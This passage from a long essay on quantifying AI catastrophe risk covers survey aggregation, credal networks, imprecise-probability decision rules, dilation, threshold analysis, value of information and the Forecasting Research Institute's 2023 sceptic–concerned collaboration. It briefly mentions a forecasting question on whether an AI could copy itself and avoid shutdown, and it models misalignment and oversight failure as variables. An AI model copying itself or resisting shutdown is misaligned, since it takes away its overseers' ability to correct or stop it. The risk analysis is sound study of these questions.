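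The essay's author replied that any single number was a poor substitute for the whole distribution, and expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean. The author compared AI risk to a house that might have faulty wiring. If a bad electrician did the work, the chance of a fire is 50 per cent a year, and otherwise it is 1 per cent. The owner should replace the wiring in the first case and do very little in the second, so a plan based on the average would suit neither.

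That is a good reason to find out who did the wiring, but not to use the geometric mean, because an insurer who based premiums on it would go bankrupt.

### The respondents' answers were not independent

The more serious objection was that drawing each step separately can understate the average risk when experts differ consistently. If one expert gives 10 per cent for each of the six steps and another gives 99 per cent, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94 per cent, which average 47 per cent. A simulation that draws each step separately from the two experts gives an average risk of only 2.6 per cent. The same reader argued that such a consistent difference probably comes from different models of the world, and that an expert who turns out to be wrong about the first step should lose credibility on the rest.

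The essay's author called this the strongest argument against the method as applied to AI risk, but thought that the results would survive it. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would produce, mostly around the question of how hard alignment would be. When the author multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, the figures rose:

| | Each step drawn separately | Each respondent's answers kept together |
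|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary average | 9.65% | 17.3% |

The author estimated that correlation might be lowering the result by about half but didn't think this was fatal. That is fair for the claim that the geometric mean is low. But the survey's expected probability of catastrophe is 17.3 per cent if each respondent's answers are kept together, nearly eleven times the headline figure and slightly above the fund's own 15 per cent. The data give no reason to think the fund overestimated the risk by neglecting uncertainty.

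The geometric mean also depended heavily on the most extreme answers. When another reader asked about outliers, the author removed the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each question (about four at each end, with 42 respondents), and the geometric mean rose from 1.6 to about 7 per cent.

### The MTAIR model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain, built in Analytica. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of Carlsmith's reviewers. The median of the reviewers' overall results is 9.15 per cent, excluding a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept the decomposition.

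The model also fits a second-order distribution to the reviewers' answers for each of the six steps. The distribution is logit-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) follows a bell curve. Its median and its variance in log-odds match those of the reviewers' answers. A step with a median of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, for instance, would have 80 per cent of its distribution between 0.09 and 0.82.

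The program draws a probability for each of the six steps independently and multiplies them. According to the article, the resulting curve shows that about 10 per cent of experts put the risk above 17 per cent and about 5 per cent above 27 per cent. In a later plot, the fitted distribution has a median below 1 per cent, and a tenth of it lies above 15 per cent.

The simulated experts behind these curves are mixtures of different people's answers, as in Bates's simulation, so they rarely have pessimistic answers at every step. The curves therefore do not describe the actual reviewers, half of whom had overall results above 9.15 per cent. The article says the real covariances between the steps are probably not zero, but the model cannot include them.

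The article is clearer than the essay about the effect of uncertainty, though. It starts with Carlsmith's numbers and gradually widens the distribution around each one. The median risk falls from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, but the mean hardly changes. The mean falls slightly because the model holds each step's median constant as it widens the distribution. If the model holds each step's mean constant instead, the mean of the product doesn't fall. The article therefore calls the apparent reduction in risk an illusion.

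Reversing the chain makes the illusion easier to see. If two probabilities are each equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, both have a mean of 0.5.

| | Risk with both probabilities fixed at 0.5 | Median risk when they vary | Mean risk when they vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs two things to go wrong | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Survival needs two things to go right | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The same uncertainty lowers the median risk in one version and raises it in the other. Someone who relied on medians would conclude that uncertainty makes the world safer or more dangerous depending on how the modeller wrote the chain.

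The article goes slightly too far when it claims that uncertainty lowers the median of a product whatever the shape of the distributions. If two independent probabilities are each 0.55 nine times in ten and 0.05 otherwise, both have a mean of 0.5. The median of their product is 0.30, which is higher than the product of their means, 0.25. Low medians are common in models of AI risk because some experts give very low answers, but they aren't mathematically inevitable.

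### What does the spread of opinion measure?

A second-order distribution fitted to a panel describes the views of the people on that panel. In the example network, the average P(H) would be 0.044 with nine doubters for every worried expert, and 0.38 with that ratio reversed. An organiser could produce either result by choosing whom to invite.

Bates's survey shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The product of the average answers was 18.7 per cent for all respondents and 29.6 per cent for self-described experts. Most of the gap came from one question, whether a misaligned AI with the power to do a lot of damage would disempower humanity. The experts' average on that question was 76 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for all respondents. Bates suggested that people who find AI worrying are more likely to become experts on it, which would make the experts' higher estimates partly a result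 of selection.

The spread of answers can also be wider or narrower than the real uncertainty. Some respondents disagreed about what "alignment" meant in the survey, so part of the variation in their answers came from how they interpreted the term. A panel whose members rely on the same mistaken benchmark, on the other hand, may agree closely and still be wrong.

Even with a perfectly representative panel, the meaning of a second-order distribution would depend on the probability it describes. For P(O), it can describe uncertainty about a real frequency, such as the share of a thousand staged incidents that the overseers would miss. For the misalignment of one particular system, there may be no such frequency. The system either is misaligned or it isn't, and a probability expresses how strongly somebody believes that it is. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains that a second-order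 distribution then indicates how much that belief would respond to new information.

The panel's answers usually don't show how far each expert expects research to move the estimate. One expert might give humanity a 50 per cent chance of survival because survival depends on something like a coin toss that no research could predict. Another might think that alignment is either very easy, with a 99 per cent chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1 per cent chance, and consider the two equally likely. Both would answer "50 per cent" in a survey, but the first expects research to leave the estimate unchanged, while the second expects it to move the estimate almost to 0 or 100 per cent. To measure this difference, a survey has to include questions about what the experts might learn and how far it would move their estimates.

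The Forecasting Research Institute took roughly this approach with a sceptical group and a concerned group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that theoretical arguments generally did not persuade the sceptics, but real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would. One of the strongest disagreements that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. If no such finding appeared, the concerned group would become less worried. The answer would therefore help analysts revise the weights on the two camps in a way that a wider survey of current opinions could not.

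## What can be concluded without agreeing on a probability distribution?

Every method that weighs values against each other needs a distribution over them, or a weight for each camp. People who cannot agree on a number for P(M) may not agree on a distribution over it either. In the example network, switching from uniform to PERT distributions over the same ranges lowered the average P(H) from 0.096 to 0.060. An analyst can instead drop the distributions, keep only the ranges, and look for conclusions that hold for every combination of values within those ranges.

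The problem is older than AI. In 1951 US intelligence specialists wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". When asked for a number, they could only place the probability between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *30 Years of Credal Networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2021).

### Credal sets and credal networks

A credal set is a set of probability distributions for one variable. It is normally convex, which means any weighted average of two members is also a member. For a true-or-false node it is an interval, such as 0.05 to 0.6 for P(M). Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* is the standard account of the general theory. Researchers began combining such sets with Bayesian networks in the early 1990s, and Fabio Cozman's paper "Credal networks" followed in 2000.

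A credal network has the nodes and arrows of a Bayesian network, but each row of each probability table holds a set of distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. Choosing one distribution from the set in every row gives an ordinary Bayesian network, so a credal network represents a family of Bayesian networks. The sets are usually "separately specified", meaning that the choice in one row does not restrict the choice in another.

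The strong extension of a credal network contains the joint distribution of every Bayesian network in the family and all weighted averages of these distributions. De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, sees little reason to add the averages, but notes that they leave the lowest and highest probabilities unchanged. An average of several distributions cannot give an event a probability above the highest they give it or below the lowest.

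For disputed parameters, the interval can run from the lowest expert's value to the highest. For sparse data, it can be calculated from the counts. If an event happens n times in N trials, the interval for its probability runs from n/(N + S) to (n + S)/(N + S), where S is the weight the analyst gives to unknown prior opinion. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (Rocchi, Stella and de Campos, 2025) uses this formula to publish models without exposing the people in the data. With S = 2, three oversight failures in ten staged incidents give an interval of 0.25 to 0.42, and 300 in a thousand give 0.299 to 0.301. The first interval is much narrower than the 95 per cent confidence interval for the same ten incidents, 0.07 to 0.65, because it allows for different prior opinions but not for sampling error.

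### Bounds for the example network

Because P(H) is linear in each parameter, its lowest and highest values occur at "corners", where every parameter is at an end of its range. Five parameters have 2⁵ = 32 corners. P(H) lies between the lowest corner value, 0.0019, where every parameter is at the low end as the doubters hold, and the highest, 0.426, where every parameter is at the high end as the worried camp holds.

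Bounding P(M given E) also requires ranges for the audit. Suppose its detection rate, P(E given M), is between 0.3 and 0.9, and its false-alarm rate, P(E given not M), is between 0.01 and 0.3. A warning multiplies the odds of misalignment by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. In the worst case for the audit, that factor is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, and a P(M) of 0.05 stays at 0.05. In the best case, it is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, which raises a P(M) of 0.6 (odds of 1.5) to about 0.99 (odds of 135). P(M given E) therefore lies between 0.05 and 0.99.

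Such intervals look useless, but some comparisons hold at every corner:

| Claim | Holds throughout? | Least favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is less likely than not | yes | P(H) = 0.426 |
| Harm is likelier with M and O than without M | yes | 0.1 against 0.03 |
| A warning never lowers P(M) | yes | no change if both audit rates are 0.3 |
| Harm is likelier with M than without M | no | 0.019 against 0.03 |
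| A misaligned system is more dangerous when oversight fails | no | 0.1 against 0.2 |
| P(H) is below a regulator's limit of 0.06 | no | P(H) = 0.426 |

The fourth claim fails even though both camps accept it. The doubters put the probability of harm at 0.019 with misalignment and 0.001 without it, while the worried camp puts it at 0.69 and 0.03. The counterexample combines the doubters' 0.019 with misalignment and the worried camp's 0.03 without it. Nobody holds that position, but specifying the sets of probabilities separately allows such combinations.

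An analyst can rule some of them out with constraints between parameters. If everyone agrees that failed oversight cannot make a misaligned system safer, the analyst can require P(H given M and O) to be at least as high as P(H given M without O), and the fifth claim then holds. The analyst can also keep each expert's network whole and check the claim in each one. The fourth claim then holds too, but this assumes that somebody on the panel has the right combination of values.

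The claims that still hold depend on the ranges. For instance, the upper limit of 0.7 for P(O) is only the end of an 80 per cent interval. If P(O) could reach 0.88, P(H) could exceed one half and the first claim would fail.

### Which disagreement widens the bounds?

Intervals permit their own form of sensitivity analysis. The analyst supposes that the experts have settled one parameter, fixes it at that value, and recomputes the bounds with everything else still in dispute. With each parameter fixed at its base value in turn, the results are:

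| Parameter settled | Bounds on P(H) | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|
| P(M) = 0.2 | 0.005 to 0.162 | 63% |
| P(H given M and O) = 0.5 | 0.004 to 0.258 | 40% |
| P(O) = 0.3 | 0.003 to 0.258 | 40% |
| P(H given M without O) = 0.05 | 0.004 to 0.399 | 7% |
| P(H without M) = 0.01 | 0.010 to 0.418 | 4% |

Unlike the bars of a tornado diagram, these figures let the other parameters take their most extreme values together. Calculating them requires no probability distributions, but the results depend on which value the experts agree on. If the experts agreed that P(M) was 0.6, the bounds would run from 0.012 to 0.426, and the width would shrink by only 2 per cent.

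### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

The number of corners doubles with every true-or-false row that has an interval. Twenty such rows give about a million corners, which a computer can check quickly in a small risk model. Sets for nodes with more states can have more than two extreme points, and the number of corners soon becomes unmanageable. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) describes a very simple network with 3³⁰ combinations, or about 200 trillion.

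Algorithms can avoid visiting every corner only for some graphs. A polytree is a graph in which at most one path connects any two nodes, ignoring the directions of the arrows. Inference on polytrees is easy for ordinary Bayesian networks but NP-hard for credal networks, so no known method stays fast on every case as a credal network grows. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* calls this difficulty a severe limit on the use of credal networks.

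Polytrees in which every node is true or false are an exception. The 2U algorithm, which Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon published in 1998, computes their exact bounds efficiently. The example network is one of these polytrees. But if the modeller adds an arrow from E to O, to allow for a company tightening oversight after a bad audit, two paths connect M to H and 2U's guarantee no longer applies.

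Approximate methods can give an interval that is too narrow or too wide, depending on the method. A local search starts with each parameter at one end of its range and switches one parameter at a time to the other end for as long as the output keeps rising. It may stop before reaching the maximum, so its interval can be too narrow. An outer approximation gives an interval that certainly contains the exact one but may be too wide. A local search can therefore disprove a claim by finding one combination of parameter values for which it fails, while an outer approximation can establish that a claim holds for all values in the ranges.

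*Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (Sangalli, Krak and De Campos, 2025) tested an outer approximation on chains, in which each node has at most one parent and one child. The method uses belief functions, which assign probability to sets of states as well as to single states. If P(M) is between 0.05 and 0.6, the method assigns 0.05 to "misaligned", 0.4 to "not misaligned" and the remaining 0.55 to "either".

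With oversight folded into the harm probabilities, the example becomes a chain from M to H. Harm has a probability of 0.019 to 0.69 with misalignment and 0.001 to 0.03 without. The lower bound on P(H) is then

0.05 × 0.019 + 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.55 × (0.019 × 0.001) = 0.0014,

compared with an exact bound of 0.0019. The last term is too small because the method multiplies the two harm probabilities where the exact calculation would use the smaller one. A similar sum gives an upper bound of 0.431 instead of 0.426.

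The method does less well on average. For chains of true-or-false nodes with randomly generated intervals, Sangalli and colleagues found that its intervals were about 19 per cent wider than the exact ones after one step and about 40 per cent wider in the long run. With five states per node, the simpler version of the method eventually gave intervals twice as wide. They conclude that the method is often too imprecise to be practical, except on true-or-false chains or in a more elaborate version that tailors the assignment to each bound. They could measure the error because exact bounds for chains were already easy to compute. It remains an open question whether the method works on graphs with several routes to harm.

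### Are the bounds too wide to use?

The main objection to intervals is that they discard too much information. The upper bound on P(H) is over 200 times the lower one, and a regulator with a limit of 0.06 cannot tell from the interval whether P(H) exceeds that limit. The interval also does not show that some values are more likely than others. With independent draws from uniform distributions, 0.426 is more than five standard deviations above the average, but the interval does not distinguish it from 0.05.

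The usual reply is that a wide interval accurately reflects a wide disagreement. That reply is strong in the example, because the worried camp does put P(H) at 0.43, and its view looks extremely unlikely only because independence is assumed. Rocchi and colleagues concede that broad bounds may end in "I don't know", but they prefer that to a precise answer that noise has made wrong.

The bounds are still the same whether one expert in a hundred holds the extreme view or ninety-nine do, so a single eccentric can set them. It also seems odd to reject 0.2 as falsely precise and then accept exactly 0.05 and 0.6 as the limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses this regress, in which sets of probabilities seem to need sets of sets, and its practical answer is to go only as far as the problem requires. A second-order distribution does not avoid the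 difficulty either, since averaging over it gives a single probability again.

Analysts who partly trust their base values can use ε-contamination. With ε = 0.1, each distribution is nine tenths the base distribution and one tenth any distribution, so a probability p ranges from 0.9p to 0.9p + 0.1. P(M) then ranges from 0.18 to 0.28, and P(H) from 0.035 to 0.16. An ε that barely changes a probability near one half can multiply the probability of a rare event. Here it lets P(H without M) rise from 0.01 to 0.109, which accounts for most of the increase in the upper bound on P(H). A model of rare harms therefore needs a smaller ε in the rows for rare events.

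### Choosing an action with a set of probabilities

A company with a single probability can choose the action with the highest expected gain, but if it has a set of probabilities, that action may differ from one probability to another. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several rules for choosing an action in this situation.

Suppose a company has four options, and that H now means the system would cause harm if anyone used it. The choice affects what is at stake but not the probability. Gains are in millions of dollars:

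| Option | Gain without harm | Gain with harm | Expected gain if P(H) = 0.002 | Expected gain if P(H) = 0.426 | Best if P(H) is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −90 | 9.8 | −32.6 | below 0.075 |
| Limited release | 4 | −16 | 4.0 | −4.5 | 0.075 to 0.2 |
| Small trial | 1 | −5 | 1.0 | −1.6 | never |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above 0.2 |

Maximin expected utility ranks each option by its lowest expected gain over the set. Under this rule the company withholds the system, because every other option loses money at 0.426. The rule nearly always gives a definite answer, even under complete ignorance, but the answer depends entirely on the least favourable probabilities in the set. It can also select an option that is not the best choice for any probability in the set, as it does with a fixed payment in Troffaes's example of a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.28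 and 0.70.

E-admissibility permits every option that is best for at least one probability in the set. Here it permits full release, limited release and withholding. It excludes the trial because, at each probability in the set, some other option is better.

Maximality rejects an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected gain for every probability in the set. It permits all four options here. The trial beats full release when P(H) is above 0.096, limited release when it is above 0.214 and withholding when it is below 0.167, so no single alternative is always better. However, drawing lots, with a 30 per cent chance of a limited release and a 70 per cent chance of withholding, would be better than the trial whether or not harm occurs. On average it gains 1.2 if there is no harm and loses 4.8 if there is. Troffaes gives an argument of this kind for preferring E-admissibility.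 If there are only two options, such as full release and withholding, maximality and E-admissibility always agree.

Both rules permit fewer options as the set shrinks. If the experts settled on 0.2 for P(M), P(H) could not exceed 0.162. Both rules would then permit only full and limited release. Maximin would switch from withholding to limited release, which would gain at least 0.8.

Critics complain that permissive rules leave people unable to decide. Defenders answer, as the Encyclopedia article does, that some options really are incomparable on the available evidence. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga raised a harder problem about sequences of choices. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets on the same toss, one after the other. One bet wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the other does the reverse. Each has an expected gain between −10 and 15, so refusing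 it is permissible. But refusing both looks irrational, because accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga claimed that no rule for sets of probabilities could forbid this, but later acknowledged in an erratum that one could. Others reply that a rule may permit refusing both without requiring it. In AI policy, a committee could similarly reject two safeguards separately although adopting both would certainly bring a net benefit, so it makes sense to assess related decisions together.

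### Dilation

Evidence can widen the bounds instead of narrowing them. Before the audit, P(M) lies between 0.05 and 0.6. After a warning it lies between 0.05 and 0.99, and after an audit with no warning it lies between 0.005 and 0.6. So the company knows before it runs the audit that either result will widen the interval. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler use the term "dilation" for cases like this, in which every possible result of an experiment gives an interval that properly includes the original one.

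The cause is disagreement about the audit. The ranges allow the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to both be 0.3, which would make the audit worthless and leave P(M) unchanged. They also allow much better audits, which push the ends of the interval outwards. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved in 1993 that dilation requires the set of distributions to include at least one in which the event and the evidence are independent, as they are here when both rates are 0.3. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) explains this result. If the experts could agree that the detection rate was at least 0.4, a warning would give 0.066 to 0.99 and no warning would give 0.005 to 0.56. Neither interval contains the original, so this is no longer dilation, although the interval is still slightly wider than before without a warning and much wider with one.

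In the most extreme cases, an observation can make a precise probability completely imprecise. The philosopher Roger White described a fair coin and a statement you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether the statement is true paints over the coin's heads and tails markings, then writes the statement on one side and its denial on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. The coin lands with the statement showing. It has landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so the probability of heads has gone from exactly ½ to anything between 0 and 1. The same would have happened if the denial had come up.

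Dilation can make people who follow maximin avoid free information. Suppose they are offered a bet that wins 15 if White's coin lands heads and loses 10 if it lands tails. Before they see which side is up, the expected gain is 2.5, so they accept. After they see it, the worst case is a loss of 10, so they refuse, whichever side it is. They would therefore pay up to 2.5 not to look.

White took such cases as evidence against using sets of probabilities at all. The Encyclopedia replies with the example of a group of people who hold different, precise opinions about the statement. They all start at ½ for heads, then move apart even though each reasons correctly, because their old disagreement about the statement has become relevant to the coin. In the same way, people who disagree about the quality of an audit come to disagree about misalignment after a warning. Other updating rules give narrower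 intervals, and *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) looks for rules under which evidence shrinks them. But getting a narrower interval by changing the rule would not give anyone more information about how well the audit works.

Evidence can also fail to narrow a very wide interval. If P(M) could be anything from 0 to 1, it would still run from 0 to 1 after any number of warnings, because Bayes' rule cannot move a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and pointed out that slightly narrower starting intervals behave reasonably. With a range of 0.001 to 0.999 and the audit's base rates of 0.6 and 0.1, six independent warnings raise the lower bound to 0.98. But with the audit's disputed rates, the lower bound never moves, because those rates include the possibility that the audit warns equally often whether or not M is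 true. The company would then learn more from testing the audit on systems whose aims it already knows than from running it again on this one.

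## When would a disputed probability change a decision?

Changing a parameter can change an output substantially without changing what anyone should do. A company that withholds an AI system whenever the probability of harm, P(H), is above 0.05 will withhold it at 0.06 and at 0.4, so a dispute that moves P(H) between those two figures doesn't affect the company's decision. A much smaller dispute, over whether P(H) is 0.045 or 0.055, determines whether the company withholds the system. To find out which disputes are worth settling, the analyst has to include the decision in the calculation.

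### Threshold analysis

In a threshold analysis, the analyst starts from the output value at which the decision changes and works back to the parameter value that would produce it. Doctors reason this way when they treat a patient only if the probability of disease is high enough. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks* (Coupé, 2000) applies the method to Bayesian networks in a chapter written with Linda van der Gaag. In their example, a small network for brain tumours, the doctor does nothing if the probability of a tumour is below 0.045, orders a CT scan if it is between 0.045 and 0.56, and starts treatment at once if it is above 0.56.

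The network gives an arbitrary patient a 0.08 probability of a tumour, so the doctor should order the scan. Let x be the probability of a tumour in a patient without metastatic cancer, which has a base value of 0.05. The sensitivity function is 0.04 + 0.8x, and it reaches the two thresholds at x = 0.006 and x = 0.65. The estimate of x could therefore be eight times too high or thirteen times too low without changing the advice. No value for the probability of metastatic cancer would change the decision to scan, because moving it from 0 to 1 only raises the probability of a tumour from 0.05 to 0.20.

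The same step works when there is evidence and the function is a curve. For a patient with severe headaches, the probability of a tumour is 0.06957 / (x + 0.06957). Here x is now the probability of severe headaches in people without a tumour, and its base value is 0.60. Coupé reports that x can fall to 0.19 before the doctor should skip the scan and treat. Solving for x gives about 0.055, so the advice to scan is more robust than Coupé reports.

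Van der Gaag and Silja Renooij later introduced the term "admissible deviation" for how far a parameter can fall and how far it can rise before the conclusion changes.

Suppose a regulator tolerates a P(H) of up to 0.05 in the example network. The base result of 0.045 passes. If P(M) is m, then P(H) is 0.01 + 0.175m, which reaches 0.05 when m is 0.229. The admissible deviation for P(M) from its base value of 0.2 is therefore 0.029 upwards and the full 0.2 downwards, because a lower probability of misalignment only reduces P(H).

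| Parameter | Base value | Value at which P(H) reaches 0.05 | Rise needed | Share of the range above that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.2 | 0.229 | 14% | 68% |
| P(O) | 0.3 | 0.356 | 19% | 57% |
| P(H given M and O) | 0.5 | 0.583 | 17% | 40% |
| P(H given M without O) | 0.05 | 0.086 | 71% | 60% |
| P(H without M) | 0.01 | 0.016 | 63% | 47% |

Every range includes values that would reverse the decision, so the analyst can't use this test to set any of the disputes aside. The test also varies only one parameter at a time, which can make the decision look safer than it is. If all five parameters are 5 per cent higher than their base values, P(H) is 0.0506 and the system fails. Coupé proposes a related measure, the minimum deviation, which is the smallest change in one or two probabilities or stakes that reverses the recommended decision.

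Evidence also changes the admissible deviations. With the other parameters at their base values, P(H given E) after an audit warning is below 0.05 only if P(M) started below 0.047, which is just outside its range. The groups that put P(M) at 0.05 and at 0.6 would both withhold the system. The warning widens the gap between their probabilities of misalignment, but they no longer disagree about what to do. If the audit finds nothing, the starting value at which the decision changes rises to 0.4, and the groups still disagree.

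### What is it worth to learn one probability?

An admissible deviation doesn't show how likely a parameter is to lie outside it, or how much anyone would gain by finding out. The value of partial information takes both into account. It is the expected gain to a decision from learning one parameter's true value before deciding:

V(θ) = E[ highest expected gain once θ is known ] − highest expected gain now.

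The expectation is over the possible values of θ. V is never negative, because somebody who learns θ can ignore it. V is zero if every value of θ would lead to the same action.

In the example, let L be the loss from harm and 0.05L the benefit of deploying the system. The expected gain from deployment is then (0.05 − P(H)) × L, and withholding gains nothing, so deployment is better only when P(H) is below 0.05.

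With uniform distributions over the ranges, the average P(H) is 0.096. Deployment would lose 0.046L on average, so the company would not deploy, although it would at the base values. Information is worth paying for only if it might show that deployment is safe enough.

With the other parameters averaged over their ranges, P(H) is 0.0155 + 0.2475m, which is below 0.05 when m is below 0.139. There is a 16 per cent chance that m is this low, and deploying in those cases gains 0.011L on average, so the value is about 0.0018L.

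| Parameter learned | First-order Sobol index | Lowest P(H) it could reveal | Chance of reversing the decision | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.42 | 0.028 | 16% | 0.0018L |
| P(H given M and O) | 0.25 | 0.044 | 6% | 0.0002L |
| P(O) | 0.13 | 0.057 | 0 | 0 |
| P(H given M without O) | 0.03 | 0.077 | 0 | 0 |
| P(H without M) | 0.01 | 0.086 | 0 | 0 |

If L is a billion dollars, the company should pay no more than $1.8 million to learn P(M), and nothing to learn P(O) alone. Uncertainty about P(O) accounts for 13 per cent of the variance in P(H), but even the most favourable value of P(O) would leave P(H) at 0.057, which is still above the threshold, so learning P(O) alone would not change the decision.

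However, learning two probabilities together can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. Learning P(M) and P(O) together is worth 0.0022L, so P(O) adds 0.0004L for a company that will learn P(M) anyway. That is twice the value of learning P(H given M and O) alone. P(O) adds this value because, when misalignment is moderately likely, knowing how well oversight works can determine whether to deploy. A funder who cut every study with a value of zero in the table would lose the value that P(O) adds.

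The values also depend heavily on how the analyst represents the dispute. Suppose P(M) is either 0.05 or 0.6, with even odds, instead of being spread uniformly between them. The average P(H) is still 0.096 and the company still withholds. But learning P(M) is now worth 0.011L, six times as much, because there is an even chance that it would lead the company to deploy. Representing two opposed camps with one broad distribution can therefore make settling their disagreement look hardly worthwhile.

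### Measuring a risk and reducing it

Learning the probability that oversight fails is different from learning whether it will fail. Coupé defines the expected value of perfect information for the second case, as the gain from knowing a variable's state. She also defines the expected value of perfect control, the gain from being able to set the state. For the example, with uniform ranges, these are worth:

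| | Learn its probability | Learn whether it is true | Make sure it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.0018L | 0.0233L | 0.0345L |
| Oversight failure | 0 | 0.0032L | 0.0054L |

A study that measured P(O) perfectly would have no value to this company, while a programme that guaranteed working oversight would be worth up to 0.0054L. The study's zero value therefore does not show that oversight is unimportant. The company might still need to measure P(O) after the programme to find out whether it had worked.

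Real investigations are imperfect, which can make their value hard to see. In the example, the company could run its audit before deciding. With the audit's probabilities at their base values of 0.6 and 0.1, a clean result lowers P(H) from 0.096 to 0.059, which is still high enough to favour withholding. A warning would only strengthen the case for withholding, so one audit is worth nothing because neither result would change the decision. If the audits' errors are independent, two clean results lower P(H) to 0.037, which is low enough to change the decision. Running both audits is therefore worth about 0.0078L, although an analyst who judged each one separately would reject both.

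### The 2023 collaboration between sceptics and the concerned

No study can measure P(M) directly, so people have to look for observable events that would change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, tried to find such events with its sceptical and concerned groups. It published the full results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

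The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had previously put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent. The eleven members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put it above 10 per cent. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each summarised the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

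They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two ranges still didn't overlap. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public responded after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly accurately.

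The participants and organisers suggested about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates and would mostly be known by 2030. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated how likely each participant would have to think a catastrophe was if the event didn't happen.

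Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions on "value of information", but they use the term differently from decision analysts. Their score measures how much uncertainty about the catastrophe an answer would remove on average. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) for a catastrophe with probability p. Entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the catastrophe is certain or impossible. They describe a typical best question for a concerned participant who initially gives the catastrophe a probability of 25 per cent. The question is about an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening. If the event happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2 per cent, and otherwise it rises to 29.7 per cent. Learning the answer would reduce the entropy from 0.56 to 0.53 on average, or by about 5 per cent. A sceptic's best question would typically reduce it by nearly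 10 per cent.

A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people's probabilities. The METR question, about whether an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, was one of the best on this score. For the median pair of participants, its answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points on average, or by about 5 per cent.

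This is partly because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up above 1 per cent, because that alone would bring the average above 0.1 per cent. The groups were also uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' best questions tended to be about alignment, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI systems. Questions about faster economic growth and government testing of AI models, which people often bring up in arguments about AI risk, gave the median member of either group very little information.

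A question can score well on entropy and still be useless for a decision. Suppose a government will restrict AI development if the risk is above 2 per cent. If it shared the views of the concerned participant above, it would restrict development whatever the answer, since 6.2 and 29.7 per cent both exceed 2 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1 per cent and would move to 3.37 per cent if an event with a 20 per cent chance occurred, and to 0.41 per cent otherwise. A government that shared this sceptic's views would have a 20 per cent chance of changing its policy.

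The two groups, with medians of 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent, likewise disagree about a policy only if its threshold falls between those figures. Some of the sceptics thought it didn't. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to treat a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying differently from a 25 per cent chance. If they are right about the threshold, further work to reconcile the estimates may be interesting but would have little effect on policy.

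The groups were also closer on some broader questions. The median sceptic put a 30 per cent probability on AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in human wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 per cent. But they disagreed about timing, with a median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group. A policy that takes decades to build might therefore look worthwhile to both groups, while an immediate pause would not.

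All these forecasts date from the spring of 2023, so they are a poor guide to what either group believes now. Most of the questions have a deadline of 2030, and until then nobody can fully check whether people change their minds as much as they predicted. Any score based on hypothetical updates has this weakness.

### Conditional trees

In a related project, the institute interviewed experts to find better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes its trees as simplified Bayesian networks. Each node is an event that makes extinction from AI by 2100 more or less likely, and the arrows need not represent causes. The scores measure sensitivity to evidence.

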